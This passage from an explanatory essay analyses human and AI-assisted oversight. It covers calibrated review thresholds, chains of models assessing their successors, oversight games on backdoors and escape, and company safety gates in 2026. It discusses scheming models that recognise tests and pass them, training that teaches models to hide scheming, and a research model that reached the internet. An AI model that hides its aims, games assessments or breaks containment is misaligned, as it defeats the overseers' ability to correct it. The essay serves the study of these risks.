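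The method also assumes that new cases and test cases are *exchangeable*, meaning that shuffling them together would make no statistical difference. That may be reasonable for a steady stream of similar insurance claims, but it is doubtful for an agent doing research, whose early choices determine the problems it meets later. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) says long research projects routinely violate the assumptions behind such guarantees. It also cites evidence that models often fail to hold back when they are most uncertain.

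*From Debate to Decision* (2026) uses a related method to decide which cases people should see. The method discards every answer whose score is too low and acts if exactly one remains. Otherwise it shows the remaining answers to a person. This gives a statistical guarantee about how often the right answer is kept, but does not ensure that the person will choose it. Raters in the study by Shi and colleagues also saw several possible answers, and they corrected fewer of the AI's errors than people without help.

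*Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (2026) asks a system the same question several times and ranks its answers by how often they occur. Its guarantee of including an acceptable answer holds only when the system has produced one in its samples. If the system gives B seven times and C three times, a cautious threshold keeps both, but if it gives the same wrong answer ten times, no threshold can recover the right one.

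*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) depends less on the agent's view of itself. It compares a proposed action with a cautious baseline, using scores from several independent signals, and adds up the differences:

Δ = |q₁(action) − q₁(baseline)| + |q₂(action) − q₂(baseline)| + …

Suppose an agent is considering emailing all of a company's customers, and the baseline is to save a draft. One signal scores privacy risk at 0.6 for sending and 0.1 for saving, and another scores the difficulty of reversing the action at 0.9 for sending and 0 for saving. The total difference is 1.4. The method penalises the agent for such differences and calibrates the size of the penalty. Its guarantees hold for any sequence of situations, even one chosen by an adversary, so new cases don't have to resemble old ones. But if a harmful action gets the same scores as the baseline, the penalty is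 zero, so people still have to choose signals that detect the harms they care about.

None of these methods finds an error that every available signal misses. They are most useful where people can regularly compare the system's confidence with known results, which is hardest for work people cannot check.

### The five questions for human reviewers

1. **Who writes the target?** EU legislators wrote the duty, but the company that provides the system designs the interface, and the organisation that uses it chooses the reviewers and how much time they get.
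2. **What measures the output?** A person's judgement, which the AI's own answer may already have influenced. Planted errors can measure how good that judgement is.
3. **What decides acceptance?** Formally, the overseer. When a system sends people only uncertain items, its confidence score decides the rest. In the fact-checking experiment, the AI's verdict stood for 85% of the sentences.
4. **What can be undone?** An overseer can reverse a decision if somebody notices the mistake. A rejected job applicant may never find out about one, and an organisation that has lost its experts may need years to train more.
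5. **What is left for people to judge?** Which cases are too important to leave to a confidence score, how often to check the confident ones, and whether the reviewers still know the work well enough to disagree with the system.

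## Using each model to vouch for the next

Human reviewers will struggle to keep up with AI research even with good tools and enough rest. Some plans for building AI far more capable than people therefore give much of the reviewing to AI too. People check one model as thoroughly as they can. If they decide to trust it, they use it to help assess a somewhat more capable successor, which then helps them assess the one after that.

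Anthropic's automated alignment researchers have already improved the behaviour of other models, but people chose the tests and decided what to do with the results. In a longer chain, people would make fewer of these decisions. A misaligned model that passed its assessment would help assess the next one.

### Two versions of the plan

Bowkis and colleagues describe a general form of the plan, drawing on proposals by Leike, Joshua Clymer and Joe Carlsmith. It starts with Agent 0, a model that is not scheming. Copies of Agent 0 work with human researchers to align Agent 1 and to estimate

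P(Agent 1 is not scheming | evidence)

If the estimate is high enough, the developer deploys Agent 1, which joins the team that assesses Agent 2. The developer hopes that each agent can do the extra research needed to assess its successor, as long as the gap in ability between them is small. But people need to know both whether Agent 1 is scheming and whether they will be able to judge its research on Agent 2.

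In Clymer's version, published in 2025, human safety researchers aim to replace themselves with AI agents and leave the alignment of superintelligence to them. He sets two conditions. The agents must be as skilled as top human experts at everything they take over, including anticipating threats and noticing where they might be wrong. They must also behave as safely during the real work as they did in tests. Clymer compares the agents with the people they would replace, who also make mistakes and leak secrets, so handing over the work could be safer even if it carries some risk.

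The second condition is harder to establish, because the real work may be equivalent to years of human effort and no test lasts that long. Clymer suggests extending the tests gradually. Agents that people trust with three months' work could help test agents on six months' work, and those could help with tests of a year. He compares alignment to a ball in a bowl, which rolls back after a small push but leaves the bowl after a hard one. In this comparison, agents notice and repair small changes in their alignment but do not recover from large ones. Clymer says he does not know whether AI systems behave like this. If they do not repair small changes, those changes can add up to a large one.

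The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, also writing in 2025, sets as a milestone AI that can safely do every kind of alignment research at least as well as top human experts. He borrows Leike's name for it, an "alignment MVP" (minimum viable product). People could still supervise such a system. Carlsmith argues that building one can't be harder than building an aligned superintelligence directly, because an aligned superintelligence would also meet this standard.

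Carlsmith's plan depends on doing the research in the right order. Agents would begin with questions that experiments can settle, such as whether a lie detector for models catches lies that researchers have planted. They would use what they learned to build better tools for judging *conceptual* research, in which people can only think and argue about questions such as which threats matter. Carlsmith also points out that people judge research partly by who did it. A reader may trust a colleague who is clearly trying to get the right answer, but has less reason to assume this of an AI system. Research on how models work internally and how their behaviour carries over to new situations could supply some of the missing evidence.

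Clymer's plan therefore needs a first model that is trustworthy with little human supervision, and steps small enough for the agents to correct whatever goes wrong. Carlsmith's plan can start with a less trustworthy model, as long as people can check its work. He even considers temporarily using a scheming model, under tight restrictions, to find out how to build one that does not scheme. For him, the risky step is moving from research that experiments can test to research that they can't.

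Both plans have a problem if tests show that the first model is scheming. Training it to pass those tests might only teach it to hide its scheming, as Google's accidental penalty taught a model to stop mentioning its shortcuts. Discarding the model and training another by a different method selects less strongly for hidden scheming, but enough attempts will still produce a scheming model that the tests miss.

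### Ten assessments in a row

Suppose ten assessments are independent, and each is 95% likely to be right. The chance that all ten are right is

0.95^10 ≈ 0.60

or about 60%. To be 95% sure of the whole chain, people would need each assessment to be about 99.5% reliable.

In practice the assessments would not be independent, because a misaligned model that passed its assessment would help assess the next model. The 60% figure still holds if each assessment is 95% reliable whenever the earlier ones were right. But after one mistake, the later assessments may be much less reliable, so the chain is unlikely to correct itself.

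Smaller steps require more assessments. If a developer replaces ten steps with twenty and the chance of error at each falls by half, to 2.5%, the chance that all twenty assessments are right is still about 60%. If the chance of error at each step falls to 1%, the chance that all are right rises to 82%.

The risk also depends on how often new models are introduced. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) expresses this kind of risk as a half-life, assuming that any failure means losing control for good. If each assessment has a 95% chance of success, the chance of still being in control falls to one half after 13 or 14 models. A company that introduced a new model every three months would reach that point in less than three and a half years.

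### How a wrong assessment could look right

This arithmetic does not show why an assessment would be wrong. Bowkis and colleagues argue that an assessment could be wrong even if no agent tries to sabotage the work.

Their argument starts with the fact that nobody can safely put a powerful model in a position to do serious harm and wait to see whether it does. Researchers have to use substitutes, such as honesty tests, readings of a model's internal states, and experiments on weaker models. Somebody then has to decide what the results imply about the powerful model, and that task is hard to supervise.

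An agent that learns from people's judgements of tasks they cannot reliably check will learn their mistakes, and its remaining errors will be the ones reviewers miss. As a result, AI research that has passed human review could contain more errors than similar human research. Once agents also design the measures of success, a flaw in one measure will affect every result that relies on it.

In most sciences, somebody eventually discovers such mistakes. Physicists who believed in the aether, for example, did no great harm in the meantime. But if alignment researchers wrongly judge a powerful model safe, they may discover the mistake only after deploying it. Bowkis and colleagues conclude that agents must do these tasks well the first time.

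They see two ways to train agents for this, and neither is ready. One is to train them on easier tasks and hope that the skill carries over. For example, an agent could learn to predict the results of existing honesty tests before being asked to design better ones. But if those tests measure honesty badly, the agent will learn to predict a bad measure. The other is to split a hard judgement into easier ones, as debate does, but current methods have no good way to recombine uncertain answers that depend on one another.

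The argument shows how the plan could fail, but not how likely that is. It also allows for one source of feedback, since developers can try their methods on models too weak to do much damage, where people can still judge the results. How much this helps depends on whether stronger models fail in similar ways.

### Ten findings that share an assumption

A safety assessment can be wrong even if every finding in it is right. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers by Agent N, each with some evidence that Agent N+1 is not scheming. If all ten rely on the same theory of how models behave, an error in that theory could undermine them all.

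Suppose a safe successor passes every test, while an unsafe one passes any given test half the time. A pass then doubles the odds that the successor is safe. If ten tests are independent, passing them all multiplies the odds by

2^10 = 1,024

People who began with even odds would now be 99.9% sure that the model was safe.

Now suppose that every test relies on the model not recognising that it is being tested. An unsafe model has a 50% chance of being able to recognise tests, in which case it passes all ten; otherwise it fails all ten. The first pass still doubles the odds that the model is safe, but nine more passes add nothing, because a model that passed the first test would also pass the rest. The odds rise by a factor of 2 instead of 1,024, and people should be only 67% sure that the model is safe. Someone who looked at the tests one at a time would see no difference between the two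 situations.

A small shared weakness also limits what testing can achieve. Suppose an unsafe model has only a 10% chance of recognising the tests, and otherwise passes each one independently half the time. Ten passes then multiply the odds by

1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5^10) ≈ 9.9

This number never exceeds 10, however many tests people add. They would learn more by investigating whether the model can recognise tests than by giving it an eleventh test.

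Some shared assumptions are easy to find, as when two papers use the same technique for reading a model's internal states. It is harder to find the ones that copies of a model share because of their common training, or that human reviewers may share because of common biases. Dependence can also appear suddenly. If a new model learns to influence its own training, every earlier result that assumed it couldn't becomes doubtful at the same time.

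Bowkis and colleagues point to methods from other safety-critical fields that map how one uncertainty affects another. They also suggest having an agent condense a large body of research into a few new studies. A second agent would try to predict the original conclusions from these studies alone, and its success would show how much of the original research they had kept. People could then read a few studies carefully instead of skimming thousands. Asking an agent to pick the most important existing papers would be simpler, but people would have to trust its choice.

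### When trial and error fails

Engineers usually build something, see what goes wrong and fix it. In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022), John Wentworth argues that people will probably survive if they can handle AI alignment this way. He therefore wants researchers to concentrate on the cases where this method fails.

Wentworth gives the example of a software executive who pays developers to reduce the number of error messages on a dashboard. The developers stop reporting errors, so the program fails silently and nobody knows what to fix. He thinks that training on human feedback has the same effect on AI, because it rewards a model when people do not see its problems.

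People can also fail to ask the right question. Suppose someone asks an AI system for a cheap fusion generator, builds it and finds that it works perfectly, but never thinks to ask whether the design could easily be turned into a bomb. Testing the generator would not lead them to ask. Other problems take too long to appear. Leaded petrol made engines run better, and its effects on people became clear only after decades of use.

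Asking an AI system what to look for may not help. Wentworth imagines a medieval lord watching an enemy make gunpowder. One adviser tells him the powder will explode, and another says the enemy is performing a ritual to see distant places. The lord knows too little chemistry to tell who is right, even if the two debate it. People deciding whether to believe Agent N about Agent N+1 could be in the same position. The lord could find out by lighting a pinch of the powder at a safe distance, which is roughly what researchers hope to do by experimenting on weak models. That test works for gunpowder because a pinch burns like the rest of the barrel, but a weak model may not behave like a strong one.

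One objection to Wentworth's argument is that organisations have always hidden their problems, yet humanity has survived. He replies that the mistakes of the twentieth century were not powerful enough to kill everyone.

Another objection is that people successfully delegate work they could never do themselves. A government can pay for a Moon landing without understanding rockets, because anyone can see whether the astronauts come back. This objection is strong where success is easy to recognise, but weaker for alignment, because a model with good aims and one hiding bad aims may behave identically until the second has a chance to act on them.

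Carlsmith offers a better reply. Much alignment research looks to him like ordinary science, in which experiments regularly show who is wrong, and people have a good record of judging that kind of work. Companies also need to evaluate research in medicine and engineering before they can automate it, so they have commercial reasons to improve the methods of evaluation. But he admits that people have a poor record in philosophy and in forecasting the distant future, and he expects building a safe superintelligence to require some research of that kind.

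Carlsmith's optimism is reasonable while models fail in ways people can see. Bowkis and colleagues agree that misalignment in current models is often easy to catch, because the models mention it in their reasoning or do something obviously deceptive. The chain depends on misalignment staying easy to catch until people develop methods that work when it isn't.

### How large each step should be

Engels and colleagues tried to measure how oversight changes as the gap in ability grows. In four games, one model played an overseer and another tried to defeat it. They scored the models with Elo ratings, a system from chess in which a player with a 400-point lead is favored ten to one. For general ability, they used ratings based on people's votes for chatbot answers. They also rated each model separately as an overseer and as an opponent in each game.

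The table shows their estimates of how often oversight would succeed against a model 400 points more capable, using the best number of intermediate steps.

| Game | What the overseer has to do | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | As a group of villagers, identify the player who is secretly eliminating them | 13.5% |
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden fault that the other model has added to a program | 10.0% |
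| Wargames | Stop an AI system from escaping from a fictional company | 9.4% |

A judge who tossed a coin would score 50% in Debate, so its much higher result is less impressive than it looks next to the others. The rates fall further as the gap grows.

More capable models were better overseers in Debate and Wargames, while greater ability hardly helped their opponents. In Backdoor Code, ability helped the opponents more, mostly because stronger models were better at writing backdoors that worked. The working backdoors were no harder to spot.

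To see what this means for step size, let G be the overseer's rating in a game and H its opponent's. The overseer wins with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

Suppose a developer wants to get from a trusted model to one that is 800 points more capable, and each extra point of general ability adds one point to a model's rating in either role. If the overseer wins at every step, its defeated opponent becomes the next overseer. The chance of success depends on how well the overseer does against a model of equal ability:

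| Number of steps | Overseer beats an equal 99.9% of the time | Overseer beats an equal 50% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.9% | 1.0% |
| 2 | 98.0% | 0.8% |
| 5 | 98.8% | 0.2% |
| 20 | 97.5% | Less than 0.001% |

In the favourable game, five steps of 160 points are much safer than one jump. Twenty steps are slightly worse than five, because each one adds another chance to fail. Engels and colleagues prove that when a game strongly favours the overseer and ability helps both sides equally, the best step is about

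400 / ln 10 ≈ 174 points

In the even game, crossing the gap in a single step almost always fails, but smaller steps do worse because they add contests that the overseer is likely to lose. Small steps help only when a model can already oversee its equals very reliably. Without that, releasing models more gradually will not make the chain safe.

The percentages for the four games are probably out of date, since they come from models available by early 2025. The researchers also told the models to be deceptive, and a misaligned model may behave differently on its own. They calculated the success of a chain from single contests, without testing whether an error at one step causes more errors later. The conclusion about step size depends less on the particular models, but it assumes that the contests are independent.

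### What would stop a model in late 2026

AI companies have begun to set conditions that a model must meet before it moves to the next stage. On September 28, OpenAI said in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should not continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning without structured safety documentation. Ideally this would be a full safety case, which OpenAI calls an "aspirational north star". The company acknowledges that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power will be hard, because each new level of capability brings new complications.

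OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, divides a model's life into research, use by staff and public release, with a review before each move. Anthropic has set conditions of a different kind:

| Gate | What the company requires | What would stop or delay the model |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: training | Safety documentation and isolation from the internet | Signs that the model has reached the internet, or gaps in the safety argument |
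| OpenAI: from research to staff use | Alignment tests and close monitoring | Misaligned behaviour in the tests |
| OpenAI: from staff use to release | Protection against misuse and misalignment at scale | Safeguards too weak for what the model can do |
| Anthropic: start of pretraining | A higher standard of security and alignment | The company's own judgement that it is not ready |
| Anthropic: use in capabilities research | A wait of 14 days | The wait itself, or a problem that staff find during it |
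| Anthropic: general release | Better filters against misuse | Filters that are still inadequate |

OpenAI has already stopped training once for a reason in this table. It paused work on its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. According to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026), software now stops a training job automatically if it detects that the model has reached the internet, and staff can halt the output of a research job within 35 seconds.

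A model can be released despite having a dangerous ability. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, a model that reaches the "High" threshold for a dangerous capability needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" needs them during development as well. In *Path to Astra*, from September 2026, OpenAI announced that Astra was its first model to reach Critical in cybersecurity. Given the right tools, Astra could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI responded by requiring stronger safeguards. A judgement that those safeguards were inadequate would have stopped the release.

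Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, announced that Anthropic, which he runs, had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes his explanation that Anthropic wanted better protection for its model weights and better alignment before going ahead. The delay did not follow any failure. Amodei calls six weeks very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in December that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days.

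The 14-day wait gives people time to study a new model before it starts to speed up the development of its successors. But the wait ends whatever they have learned, and two weeks may be too short to find a failure that appears only in long projects. Anthropic describes the wait as an experiment. It covers capabilities research, so it does not by itself prevent a new model from helping with safety assessments.

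Amodei also wants laws that would limit how fast AI can improve itself. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts, with little argument, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. This objection matters for the chain because extra time helps only if people have methods that would improve with it.

The gates can stop a model when somebody sees a problem, such as a failed test, a breach of containment or a weak filter. They are much less likely to stop the model that worries Bowkis and colleagues, whose persuasive safety case contains an error nobody has noticed. A delay would help only if somebody used the time to find the error.

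Outside assessors have a better chance of finding one. In November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would work inside the company to examine its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring. Their independence is valuable mainly if they also use different methods. Four teams that relied on a model's written reasoning could all miss the same problem if that reasoning was misleading.

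### The five questions for a chain of models

1. **Who writes the target?** The developer decides how much risk to accept. Later in the chain, AI systems would increasingly choose the tests that their successors have to pass.
2. **What measures the output?** Tests, monitoring and experiments on weaker models, all of which are substitutes for watching the new model in situations where it could do serious harm.
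3. **What decides acceptance?** In late 2026, reviewers and executives at the company that built the model. In Clymer's plan, AI agents would eventually take over.
4. **What can be undone?** A developer can withdraw a model whose faults come to light. If that model helped to assess its successors, people would also have to reassess each of them, using an earlier model or none.
5. **What is left for people to judge?** Whether the first model deserves their trust, and which assumptions its safety evidence has in common. They also have to decide when to stop handing over work, while they still understand enough of it to make that decision.
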